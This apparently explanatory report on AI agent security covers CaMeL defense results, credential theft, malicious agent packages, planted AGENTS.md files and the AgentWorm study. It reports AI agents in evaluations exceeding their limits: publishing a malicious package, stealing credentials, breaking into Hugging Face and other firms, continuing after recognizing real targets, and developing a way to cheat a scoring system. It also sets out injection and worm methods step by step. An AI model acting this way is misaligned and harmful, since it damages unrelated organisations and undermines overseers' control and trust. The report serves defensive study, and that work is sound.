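No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL with any model. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test, which partly explains its low completion rates. Excluding the refused tasks, it completed 91.1% of the remaining 45 without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

The newer models lose much less than the older ones. On a second benchmark, with 112 industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5's score fell from 87.5% to 79.5% with multi-CaMeL. Fable 5's fell further, from 88.4% to 67.9%, so even a strong model can lose a lot.

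Most of the failures occur because CaMeL commits to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can open a file, find that it needs another and fetch it. A CaMeL agent can do this only if its program already allowed for it. In some maintenance tasks, a specialized agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The coordinating agent had written its program in advance and continued without detecting the substitution.

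CaMeL also needs better documentation than many tools have. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's result before receiving one, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added the exact format of the result to every tool description. They consider this a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools. The job would be bigger for someone connecting many MCP servers, because most tool descriptions contain little detail.

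These figures understate how much full protection hinders the agent, because Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off all of CaMeL's policies, the rules about where data may go. They tested only the fixed plan, so their runs don't show whether CaMeL would have caught a swapped address. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on the policy checks halves CaMeL's task completion in AgentDojo's banking section.

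Results also vary between evaluations. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own defense. The researchers had adapted CaMeL's published code to fit their test, which may have affected CaMeL's score. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is significantly slower than lightweight defenses such as filters, partly because the privileged model has to write a long program.

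On the benchmark, GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks with CaMeL and was no safer, since none of the attacks worked even without it. But the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as general immunity. They point to the public competition in which attackers compromised every frontier model at least once. CaMeL's fixed plan doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack, so it should also work against attacks with new wording. Losing 13 to 21 percentage points of completed tasks for this protection seems reasonable for an agent that handles payroll, but much less so for one that sorts newsletters.

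### Gaps in the tracking and later improvements

CaMeL can lose track of untrusted data when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL on GPT-5.2. A user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' data from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction. The coordinating agent had the data summarized and included the summary in its request to the third agent, which handled messages.

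The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a line to its program that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. The researchers call this "boundary laundering" because the text became trusted just by passing from one agent to the next.

They also prove that the problem extends beyond this example. Suppose a system has at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, and users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another tool. Then some request will let untrusted data shape an agent's plan, even if every agent runs CaMeL. This is because agents call each other as tools, so a result that one agent passes on can become another agent's instructions.

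Multi-CaMeL fixes this by sending instructions and data separately. The coordinating agent writes "send the summary to the recipient" as its instruction and attaches the summary and the recipient's name as data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result. The receiving agent's privileged model receives the instruction but not the attached data, which keep their labels. So far this works only when agents form a strict hierarchy. Agents that share a memory or write to each other freely would need further rules.

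Garby and colleagues found subtler gaps in CaMeL's interpreter. For example, a program might mark a customer as rich, then remove the mark if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that removes the mark never runs. CaMeL labels a value as secret only when a line that depends on a secret changes it, so the mark stays public even though it reveals that the balance is high. An attacker can't easily exploit this, because the privileged model writes the program without seeing the attacker's text.

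CaMeL can also leak data because it retries after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, so an attacker could work out the whole secret with enough attempts. Multi-CaMeL avoids this leak because it doesn't retry, but it still has CaMeL's problem with lines that never run.

To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and verified its rules for tracking data with the proof checker Lean. With its own checks on, an agent they built in the language completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL does without its policy checks. The agent resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Those two show that a proof about how data flows doesn't rule out every harmful result.

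Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because what they see affects almost every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to such agents, which then use about 1.9 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process. Adding a check that compares several views of the screen raises this to about 6.6 times. Some attacks still succeeded, including an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice. If the agent's plan already includes a step for closing cookie notices, the attacker can get the click without changing the plan.

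### Whether products use these designs

It is unclear whether any widely used agent ran on CaMeL or a similar design by late 2026. The evaluations from that year tested research code on benchmarks, and none describes a company using such a design for daily work. There is some commercial interest, since Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's inventors, now works at AI Sequrity Company.

CaMeL needed more work before businesses could rely on it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three security gaps. CaMeL trusts the user's initial request, which may contain text the user copied from somewhere else. It doesn't stop an attacker from distorting the answer the user reads. It can also leak information indirectly, for example through how long a program takes to run.

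The policies may be a greater obstacle. In April 2025 Willison hoped for a version with well-chosen default policies and a clear interface, so that ordinary users wouldn't have to write their own. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any policies, partly because any choice among the many possible ones would have been arbitrary. A shop using CaMeL would have to choose policies for its own customers, couriers and suppliers.

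## How credentials carry harm from one agent to connected systems

CaMeL and similar designs, which control what an agent does with its owner's data, can't stop a thief from using a copied key, such as the one to the shop's cloud account. Stolen credentials can therefore spread harm well beyond the agent's machine, sometimes to companies that never used the agent.

### What a program on the agent's machine can read

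An agent, its scripts and its packages can read many credentials from environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Developers put keys there to keep them out of source code, which other people may see. But a program normally passes these variables on to the programs it starts, so a skill's script can inherit the agent's keys. On Linux, a program can usually also read the environment variables of other programs running under the same account, including programs unrelated to the agent.

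Other credentials are in configuration files. Tools for cloud services, code hosting and package registries save their logins on disk so that users don't have to log in every time. Many software projects also keep their keys in a file named .env.

Build systems, which automatically test and publish software when programmers change the code, often hold powerful credentials. These may let them release new versions to customers or alter a company's cloud servers. Some companies now run coding agents inside build systems. Microsoft warns that an attacker could influence such an agent through an issue, such as a bug report, or a proposed code change. If the agent's environment contains the build system's keys, someone who can only file a bug report may be able to reach them.

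Credentials can also leave a machine without any attacker. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that the security vendor NordLayer found with its own monitoring product. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes, and the project's instructions directed it to a file containing an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service. The file also contained production passwords and credentials for the company's human resources and business intelligence systems. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service.

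The assistant later worked in a new copy of the project that didn't have the file, so it collected all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. It then recognized what it had done and recommended replacing the credentials.

NordLayer describes a company's AI assistant that needed only a GitLab token but read a file that also held other credentials. Because tool results go to the model, one careless read can expose a whole file to the AI provider. The company could have kept the other credentials somewhere else. Sending a password to an AI provider is much less serious than sending it to a thief, and NordLayer doesn't report that anyone misused the credentials, but the company no longer controlled who had copies. NordLayer sells a product that detects such leaks, and its account doesn't show how common they are.

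In a second case from NordLayer, a company's MCP connection appeared to block an assistant from reading internal pages in Confluence, a documentation system. An employee asked whether an API token (a credential that lets a program use an account) would get around the block, and it did. The restriction applied only to the MCP connection. The employee's account could still open the pages, and so could any program with a token for that account.

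### Stored secrets and newly issued tokens

If someone steals a password or API key, the owner can rotate the credential, which means replacing it so that the service no longer accepts the stolen copy.

Cloud companies have tried to reduce the number of stored keys by having programs request short-lived tokens when they need them. For example, a machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud can have a "managed identity". A program on the machine asks a local service for a token, and Azure issues one without a password because the request comes from that machine.

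Build systems can use a similar method based on the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard. GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, gives a job a signed statement that identifies the job's repository. If the owner has told a cloud provider to trust that repository, the provider exchanges the statement for an access token.

Both methods are safer than leaving a permanent key in a file, because a stolen token soon expires. But malicious code running on the machine or in the build job can usually request new tokens too, so this is another case of ambient authority.

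Changing passwords doesn't invalidate such a token after it is stolen, because no password was used to issue it. A typical token states whom it represents and when it expires, and carries the issuer's digital signature. The receiving service checks the signature and the expiry time. Malicious code that is still running can also request another token when the first expires.

The right response depends on what the attacker has obtained:

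| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|
| A password or API key | Log in from another computer | Replacing it |
| A short-lived access token | Use the account's permissions until the token expires | Expiry, revocation, or removing the permissions |
| A refresh token, which a program exchanges for new access tokens | Keep getting access, sometimes for months | Revoking the refresh token, and any access tokens still in use |
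| Code running where a service issues tokens | Request new tokens repeatedly | Removing the code and limiting the machine's or job's permissions, then dealing with tokens already issued |
| The key a service uses to sign tokens | Create valid tokens without asking anyone | Replacing the signing key and rejecting tokens signed with the old one |

### Microsoft's agent-framework package

On November 17, 2026, an attacker used both kinds of theft in two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. The versions appeared on PyPI under the official package's name. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*, both also installed the toolkit's genuine core, so developers' agents kept working normally.

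The package added a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the malicious code could run when a developer opened any Python program in the same environment, even one that didn't use Microsoft's toolkit. Attackers had already used this method in March against LiteLLM, a package that connects software to language models (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that PyPI quarantined the first malicious version, 1.26.1, after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker published version 1.26.2, which PyPI removed after about eight minutes. The malicious versions were available for roughly 39 minutes in total. The second release showed that the attacker could still publish after PyPI quarantined the first.

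The code searched for environment variables whose names suggested passwords, tokens or cloud accounts. It tried to read the environments of up to 300 other running programs. It also copied .env files and the credentials saved for Azure, Git, Docker, Hugging Face and several package tools, then sent everything it collected to an outside web address in one request.

It also asked for new tokens. According to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*, the Azure requests covered the following services:

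- Azure's management system, which controls cloud machines and other resources.
- Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys.
- Azure Storage, which holds files and other data.
- Microsoft Graph, which can give access to email, files and user directories.
- Azure's AI services.

The code also requested OIDC tokens from Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, and the second version added requests to GitHub Actions. A Key Vault token could have been particularly valuable because, if the machine's identity had permission to read the vault, the attacker could have obtained secrets that weren't stored on the machine.

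The security company StepSecurity stressed that the code only attempted these requests, and that nobody had confirmed whether any service issued a token. A laptop outside Azure would have no managed identity to use, but a build machine with broad cloud permissions could have given the attacker extensive access.

StepSecurity advised owners to isolate affected machines before starting Python again and to rebuild them from a clean base. Replacing stored secrets wouldn't cancel tokens that services had already issued, so StepSecurity also recommended reviewing the permissions of managed identities and build jobs. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system able to request new tokens "is itself a credential".

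It is also unclear how many machines ran the code. The package had about 192,500 downloads a month across all its versions. TechRadar estimated about 150 malicious downloads from a normal rate of 287 an hour. That rate gives 148 for the first version's 31 minutes, or about 187 including the second version. Both numbers are guesses about downloads, not counts of affected machines, because some downloads would have been of older versions and one company's build system can download the same package many times.

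Developers could have protected existing projects with a lock file, which records the exact version of each package to install. A project locked to the clean version, 1.26.0, would have kept installing it, although IT-Administrator writes that lock files would not have helped. New projects and those that updated the package during those 39 minutes were at risk.

None of the security companies explained how the attacker got permission to publish. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026), citing The Register, says researchers suspected someone had gained access to a publishing account. That would fit an earlier attack in May 2026, when, according to StepSecurity, an attacker used compromised publishing credentials to upload three malicious versions of durabletask, another official Microsoft package. Microsoft confirmed that compromise.

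ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales* reports that nobody had linked the November attack to a known campaign. Microsoft made some of its code repositories private while it investigated. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that at the end of November Microsoft still couldn't say when it would reopen the toolkit's repository.

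A few infections can lead to a much larger attack, because a stolen credential may let the thief publish another package. The SANS Internet Storm Center reports that attackers collected credentials through a compromise of TanStack, a set of web development packages, on May 11, 2026. A week later, they used those credentials to publish a malicious version of Nx Console, an add-on for a popular code editor, and breached GitHub through it. Self-spreading packages automatically use the credentials they steal to publish more infected packages.

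### The package an Anthropic evaluation agent published

An AI agent carried out a similar attack on its own during a security test, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026). Anthropic had asked its model Claude Mythos 5 to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet available.

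The model found setup instructions for the fictional company's employees that included installing a Python package that didn't exist. It created a malicious package with that name and published it on the real PyPI. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but mistakenly concluded that the registry was part of the simulation.

The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs Python packages and scans them for malware. The package's code took the company's credentials from the scanner and sent them to a collection point the model had set up. The model then used them to access more of the company's infrastructure.

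The scanner was built to examine hostile software, but it held credentials that worked elsewhere. Anthropic believes the company's system treated PyPI packages as safe to install. Liu and colleagues tested skills with fake keys, so stolen keys would have been useless to an attacker. Anthropic doesn't describe any harm on the other 14 systems. The security company's losses depended mainly on what its scanner could reach, not on how many other people had installed the package.

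Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had led to this incident and two others in which its models entered real systems. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real. In the other, an internal research model read credentials from an exposed web page and broke into a company's application, but stopped when it realized that the target was real. By July 30, Anthropic had contacted two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

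### The Salesloft Drift thefts

An attacker can reach many victims through one supplier that holds credentials for all of them, without running code on each victim's machine. Salesloft's Drift was such a supplier in August 2025. Companies put its AI chat agent on their websites and connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, sales leads and support cases. Drift held access tokens for those Salesforce accounts.

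Google's threat intelligence researchers reported that an attacker stole these tokens and used them between August 8 and August 18 to export data from many companies. Google later estimated that the campaign might have affected more than 700 organizations. Because the tokens were valid and belonged to an application that Salesforce customers had approved, the attacker didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce or trick the chat agent with a hostile message.

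The stolen records contained more credentials, because people often paste keys and passwords into support cases. The attacker searched the data for these credentials. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its API tokens in the data stolen from its account. It replaced all of them, although it had seen no suspicious activity connected to them.

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens. This ended the attacker's access to the connected Salesforce accounts, but it couldn't recover the exported data or disable any credentials the data contained. Each affected company had to search its own records for those credentials. A customer could have lost its data even if every employee had a strong password and a second login step, because Drift's tokens worked without either.

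### How OpenAI's agents moved through Hugging Face

The best-documented case of credentials from one system giving access to another is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. The intruders were agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its products. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

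OpenAI described the incident in a technical report in August and hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct separately for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days.

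No outsider had compromised the agents, and their intentions made little difference to which credentials Hugging Face lost. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the independent investigation, adds that they developed a way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn’t trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

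OpenAI's network limits were meant to keep the agents off the internet, but the limits failed on July 8. Two days later, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials that were already exposed in a public dataset. The credentials let the agents upload files to the site as those users. The agents combined this access with flaws in Hugging Face's software to reach production servers, and found credentials for other systems.

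| Credential | What it opened for the agents |
|---|---|
| 14 exposed user credentials | Ordinary accounts that could write to Hugging Face |
| Credentials in a production server's environment | Hugging Face's programming interface and cloud storage |
| A server's service token, then a secret for an access management tool | A list of about 54 connected destinations and a view of a computing cluster |
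| A VPN key | Hugging Face's internal network, including protected code repositories |
| A private key for the code repositories | Private source code, and the ability to propose a change and start an automated build |
| A key for signing access tokens | Forged tokens, one of which the agents used to download a 731-megabyte private file |

Some of these steps used stored secrets, as in the Microsoft attack, and others used newly issued tokens. The agents collected temporary credentials that the compromised servers could request from their cloud provider. They also found database passwords, messaging tokens and dozens of keys for outside services. Many companies keep such credentials together so that their software can use them easily, but this also helps an intruder who reaches that software.

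Network protections can fail when an attacker steals a credential that grants access to the network. Hugging Face allowed access to its code repositories only from its internal network, and this protection worked until the agents obtained the VPN key. They used the key to connect an outside computer to the network and could then reach the repositories from that computer.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers that process datasets. They gained full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained what OpenAI calls administrator-equivalent access to a connected cluster, although its detailed account describes some of this access as read-only. They started their own programs in other connected clusters. They went from one compromised server to administrative access across several clusters in less than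 13 hours.

The agents moved this quickly partly because they shared credentials on an improvised message board that agents in other test runs could read. Hugging Face's production credentials appeared there 26 minutes after an agent first obtained data from a production server. Greenblatt estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and July 13.

Narrow permissions limited what the agents could do with one set of stolen credentials. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol obtained temporary credentials from a Hugging Face server and tried to use them to explore the cluster. They allowed it to read information about that server and the program running on it, but the cluster refused its requests for broader lists and stored secrets. The theft gave the agents no further access, but the intrusion continued because another agent soon found a more powerful credential on the same kind of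 server. Short-lived credentials restricted to one task apply the same principle more widely.

The agents also entered accounts at companies that had no part in the test. The Decoder reports that they used credentials for four accounts on four other services, two of them with read-only access. The agents used one account to store stolen credentials and attack files. OpenAI found no evidence that they had compromised that service beyond the account itself.

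### What OpenAI and Hugging Face had to replace

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. On July 20, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. The stolen credentials covered user accounts, databases, cloud services, messaging, the VPN and source code, so replacing only the original 14 would have left most of the agents' access in place. OpenAI's report doesn't list everything Hugging Face had to replace.

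Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems in late June, when they used a shared credential for an internal package server to gain administrator access. The server supplied software to many test environments, and OpenAI had given them all the same credential. After finding the compromise on July 5, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and removed the shared credential from new test environments. It restarted the cyber evaluations on July 7, and the agents reached the internet the next day through a different flaw.

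On July 13, agents stole the key that the package server used to sign access tokens, which let them create administrator tokens that the server accepted as genuine. Six days later, agents using a different research model found a copy of the key that the earlier agents had left on the server. With it, they could create a new administrator token without repeating the earlier break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes this second theft.

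OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC on July 19. At 14:43, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents used stolen cloud credentials to list and read 956 secrets from a central store, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Staff began stopping the active test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used to exchange messages. It reinstalled compromised machines, removed the package server from the research environment, and began rebuilding the affected cluster, database and storage. Deleting the accounts alone would not have been enough, because anyone with a copy of the signing key could have created another administrator token as long as the server accepted that key.

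## How a compromise persists and spreads to other agents

Replacing stolen credentials doesn't end a compromise if the attacker has also changed the files an agent reads when it starts. The agent will read the attacker's text again in its next session and may act on it with its new credentials. If it exchanges messages with other agents, it can also pass the text on to them.

### Files an agent loads at every start

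An agent's harness loads several kinds of file at every start:

- Instruction files tell the agent how to work. Many coding agents read a file named AGENTS.md in the folder where they start, and Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md.
- Memory files can include a list of tasks to do later as well as saved facts.
- Settings files list the agent's MCP servers and permissions. They can also contain hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session.

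A hostile email normally stops affecting an agent once the session ends. But if the email gets the shop's support agent to add a line to its instruction file, the harness will load that line in every later session, even if someone deletes the email. The line has roughly the operator's authority, as does the text of an installed skill.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe a persistent compromise as a sequence of three events, W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A, where ≺ means "happens before". The agent writes attacker-influenced text to a file f (W), the harness later loads f into the model's context (R), and the agent then takes a risky action (A). As with the lethal trifecta, an owner may have good reason to allow each event on its own. They argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing for an agent, because the hostile text does nothing until a model reads it.

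Hooks are an exception because the harness runs them without going through the model. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* describes a flaw the security company Check Point found in Claude Code. A setting hidden in a project's folder ran an attacker's command as soon as the agent opened the project. Another project file could start a malicious MCP server without warning. Updates have fixed both flaws, but Check Point says many coding agents still automatically trust settings that come with someone else's code.

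The same article describes how much an instruction file can change a model's behavior. An attacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies used Claude Code, which at first refused to help. The attacker then put instructions for security testing in CLAUDE.md, and Claude Code followed them in all later sessions. Over 34 sessions, the attacker's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands. The attacker controlled the agent from the start, so the case doesn't show how easily an outsider could plant such a file.

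A malicious software package can plant an instruction file. In April 2026, NVIDIA described a compromised code library that detected when it was running inside Codex and wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to programs and leave the change out of its summaries. OpenAI replied that this adds little risk beyond that of the compromised library. That is a fair point, because the library's code could already do a lot of harm, but the instruction file could stay on the machine after the developer removed the library.

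### The planted file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, a known malicious package. The agent was following a planted AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, which looked like ordinary engineering notes. Nobody knew how the file had got there.

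A website can save a file to Downloads without a click and choose its name and contents. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but a text file doesn't trigger that protection. Forever Security built a web page that planted a file this way, which shows that the method works but doesn't prove that the customer's file came from a website.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of tests, most of which used a harmless substitute for the real package. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. The agent first changed its own settings, which apply to the whole computer, so every later session would run the attacker's command, whichever project the user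 opened.

Claude Code was harder to compromise. The researchers wrote a different file for it, and about half the time this file made the agent send its user's login token to a server they controlled.

Both rates are far higher than the few percent that the best models show in tests with hostile emails and web pages. One likely reason is that the agents were reading a file they normally obey. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, cautions that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures. The company says about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads. If its customers are mostly companies, the share among individual users could be much lower.

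A developer could make the agent ignore instruction files in Downloads, which would close this particular route without affecting ordinary projects. Forever Security therefore seems too pessimistic when it argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. The route has become wider, since Cornelißen notes that Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md since September when a folder has no CLAUDE.md.

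### How AgentWorm infects an agent

If a planted file also tells the agent to pass its contents on, it becomes a worm, an attack that copies itself from one victim to the next. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built one in *AgentWorm* for OpenClaw, the agent whose skill registry hosted the ClawHavoc campaign. An earlier laboratory worm, Morris II, spread between email assistants but did not take lasting control of them.

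OpenClaw works with more than 50 messaging platforms, where agents can share group chats with people and other agents. At every start it loads AGENTS.md and a second file, SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality. It doesn't check who last changed them, and by default the agent can edit them itself. The worm uses this in three phases:

1. **Persistence.** An infected agent persuades another to add the attacker's text to its AGENTS.md. One part goes among the steps for starting a session and another among the rules for chatting.
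2. **Execution.** When the target next starts, it reads the file and carries out the payload, which is whatever harmful task the attacker chose.
3. **Propagation.** When the target next replies in a shared chat, the added rule leads it to send the attack to the others there.

In one example, an infection spread through a group chat without any action by the attacker after the first agent was infected. That agent welcomed a newcomer and asked it to add some setup steps. The newcomer thought the request was legitimate and added them within a minute. When a third agent joined and said hello, the newcomer sent it the same request 35 seconds later.

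The researchers tested three routes. The infected agent could share a link to a web page, recommend a malicious skill or send the text directly. They combined each route with three payloads, which collected information about the computer, wasted its resources or fetched new instructions from the attacker's website. They used an unmodified version of OpenClaw and ran each of the nine combinations 50 times on each of five models, for 2,250 trials. The infected agent had up to three attempts per trial, each up to eight conversational turns long.

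A trial counted as a success only if all three phases worked. The attacker's text had to be in AGENTS.md, the payload had to leave a trace on the computer after a restart, and the target had to include the attack in its reply to a routine message. All three happened in 63% of trials.

| Model | Persistence | Execution | Propagation | All three | All three, first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
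| MiniMax M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% | 22% |

Kimi K2.5 often saved the attacker's text but later refused to run the payload. Some agents that refused still passed the attack on, and Zhang and colleagues call them "asymptomatic carriers". An owner who watches only for harmful commands would not notice them.

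Retrying raised the worm's success rate, but by less than independent attempts would have, as in other injection tests. Against Kimi, the worm succeeded 22% of the time with one attempt and 40% with three. If the attempts had been independent, three would have succeeded about 53% of the time.

Attacks through skills succeeded most often, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Against GLM-5, most attacks by the other two routes failed, but 90% of those through skills succeeded. However, the researchers installed the skill packages in advance, so the 82% may not account for agents that decline to install the skill and doesn't account for scanners that block it on ClawHub.

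Zhang and colleagues' results contradict their claim that success depended only on the route, not the payload. The three payloads succeeded 69%, 62% and 57% of the time, and with 750 trials each, the gap between the highest and lowest is too large to put down to chance.

In 90 further trials, the researchers restarted an infected agent five times, and the attacker's text was still in AGENTS.md every time. On average, the agents ran the payload again after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. None of them recognized the text as hostile and removed it.

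### From one infected agent to many

A worm also has to survive being copied. The researchers followed 30 infection chains for each route, each for up to five hops from one agent to the next. The table gives the average success rate per hop and the share of chains that would survive five hops if that rate stayed constant.

| Route | Success per hop | Chains surviving five hops at a constant rate | Average hops completed |
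|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.96 | 0.96⁵ ≈ 82% | 4.8 |
| Web page | 0.86 | 0.86⁵ ≈ 47% | 4.1 |
| Direct message | 0.74 | 0.74⁵ ≈ 22% | 3.0 |

Skills and web pages reach each new agent unchanged. With direct messages, a model has to write the text out again at each hop, and the text gradually becomes vaguer and less commanding, so the 22% estimate for five hops is probably too high. If the 0.74 success rate is the average over all hops attempted, nearly all of the 30 chains must have failed before completing the fifth hop, because they averaged only three.

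To estimate how far the worm could spread, Zhang and colleagues used a standard model of infectious disease. Each infected agent contacts k others per cycle and infects each healthy one with probability p, the attack success rate. At the start, when almost every contact is healthy, each infected agent causes k × p new infections per cycle. With five contacts, this gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for MiniMax and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi.

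Infected agents also stay infected, so their number grows 5.2-fold per cycle with MiniMax and threefold with Kimi. Starting from one agent, the worm would infect at most 5.2⁵ ≈ 3,800 of the roughly 40,000 active OpenClaw agents in five cycles with MiniMax. The paper says in one place that the worm would reach nearly all of them in about five cycles, but its other estimate, seven to eight cycles, fits the growth model better.

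Growth slows as more contacts turn out to be infected already. Owners also clean up a share γ of the infected agents each cycle, though these can catch the worm again. The infection eventually settles at a level where new cases balance cleanups:

long-run infected share = 1 − γ꜀ / β꜀, where β꜀ = ln(1 + k × p) and γ꜀ = −ln(1 − γ)

The logarithms turn changes per cycle into continuous rates, β꜀ for spread and γ꜀ for cleanup. If owners clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, γ꜀ is 0.051, and the infected share settles at 95% with Kimi and 97% with MiniMax. If they clean up half, γ꜀ rises to 0.693, and the share settles at 1 − 0.693/1.099 = 37% with Kimi and 1 − 0.693/1.649 = 58% with MiniMax.

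The worm still spreads when owners clean up half the infected agents each cycle, because the number of infected agents more than doubles in that time. With Kimi, the number triples and the cleanup halves it, leaving 1.5 times as many as before. Growth stops only when so many agents are infected that most of the worm's contacts are with agents that already have it. To eliminate the worm, owners would have to clean up more than two-thirds of infected agents per cycle with Kimi, and more than 81% with MiniMax.

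In the model, persistence also gives even a weak attack many chances to spread. If owners clean up only 5% of infections per cycle, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average. At a success rate of 2.5%, about what Gray Swan found for the best models, an infected agent would cause 0.125 new infections per cycle, but up to 2.5 before its owner cleaned it up. The formula gives a long-run infected share of about 56%.

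### How far to trust the projection

These projections call for a lot of caution because Zhang and colleagues ran all their agents on one physical computer, with a program that relayed messages between them. Real chats contain people who might notice a strange request, unrelated messages that distract the model, and filters that remove suspicious text. The researchers expect a real worm to spread more slowly and succeed less often.

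The model assumes that every agent contacts five others chosen at random each cycle. Real agents probably deal mostly with the same few contacts, so a worm would soon run out of new targets nearby. With only one contact per cycle and half the infected agents cleaned up, the worm dies out even in the model. A cycle is one round of contacts, so the projection doesn't predict how many hours or days an outbreak would take.

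But a compromise can keep spreading between two kinds of agent even when neither kind could sustain an outbreak alone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) considers this case. Suppose each infected support agent infects, on average, 0.5 other support agents and 0.6 coding agents, and each infected coding agent infects 0.5 other coding agents and 0.6 support agents. Within each kind, an infection leads to only 0.5 more, but across both kinds it leads to 1.1 more. In Matsuoka's own example, the combined figure is 1.092, and better isolation and limits on persistence reduce it to 0.381. Matsuoka's numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real agents.

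The model also treats every contact as a fresh chance with the same success rate, although the retry results suggest that some agents keep resisting. This makes the 56% figure for a weak attack especially doubtful. The rate also leaves out asymptomatic carriers, which refuse the payload but still spread the worm, so it is too low in this respect. Kimi passed the attack on in 55% of trials, which would give 2.75 new infections per cycle instead of 2.0.

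None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose best models resist injection much better than most others. The projection also assumes that all 40,000 agents run the same model with default settings, and that a cleaned agent can be reinfected. But an owner who has just discovered an infection might turn on a sandbox, which stopped the worm completely in the researchers' tests.

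The trials are good evidence that a worm can persist and copy itself among OpenClaw agents running these models. The 37% to 58% range follows from the model's assumptions and shouldn't be treated as a forecast.

### Spread between different kinds of agent

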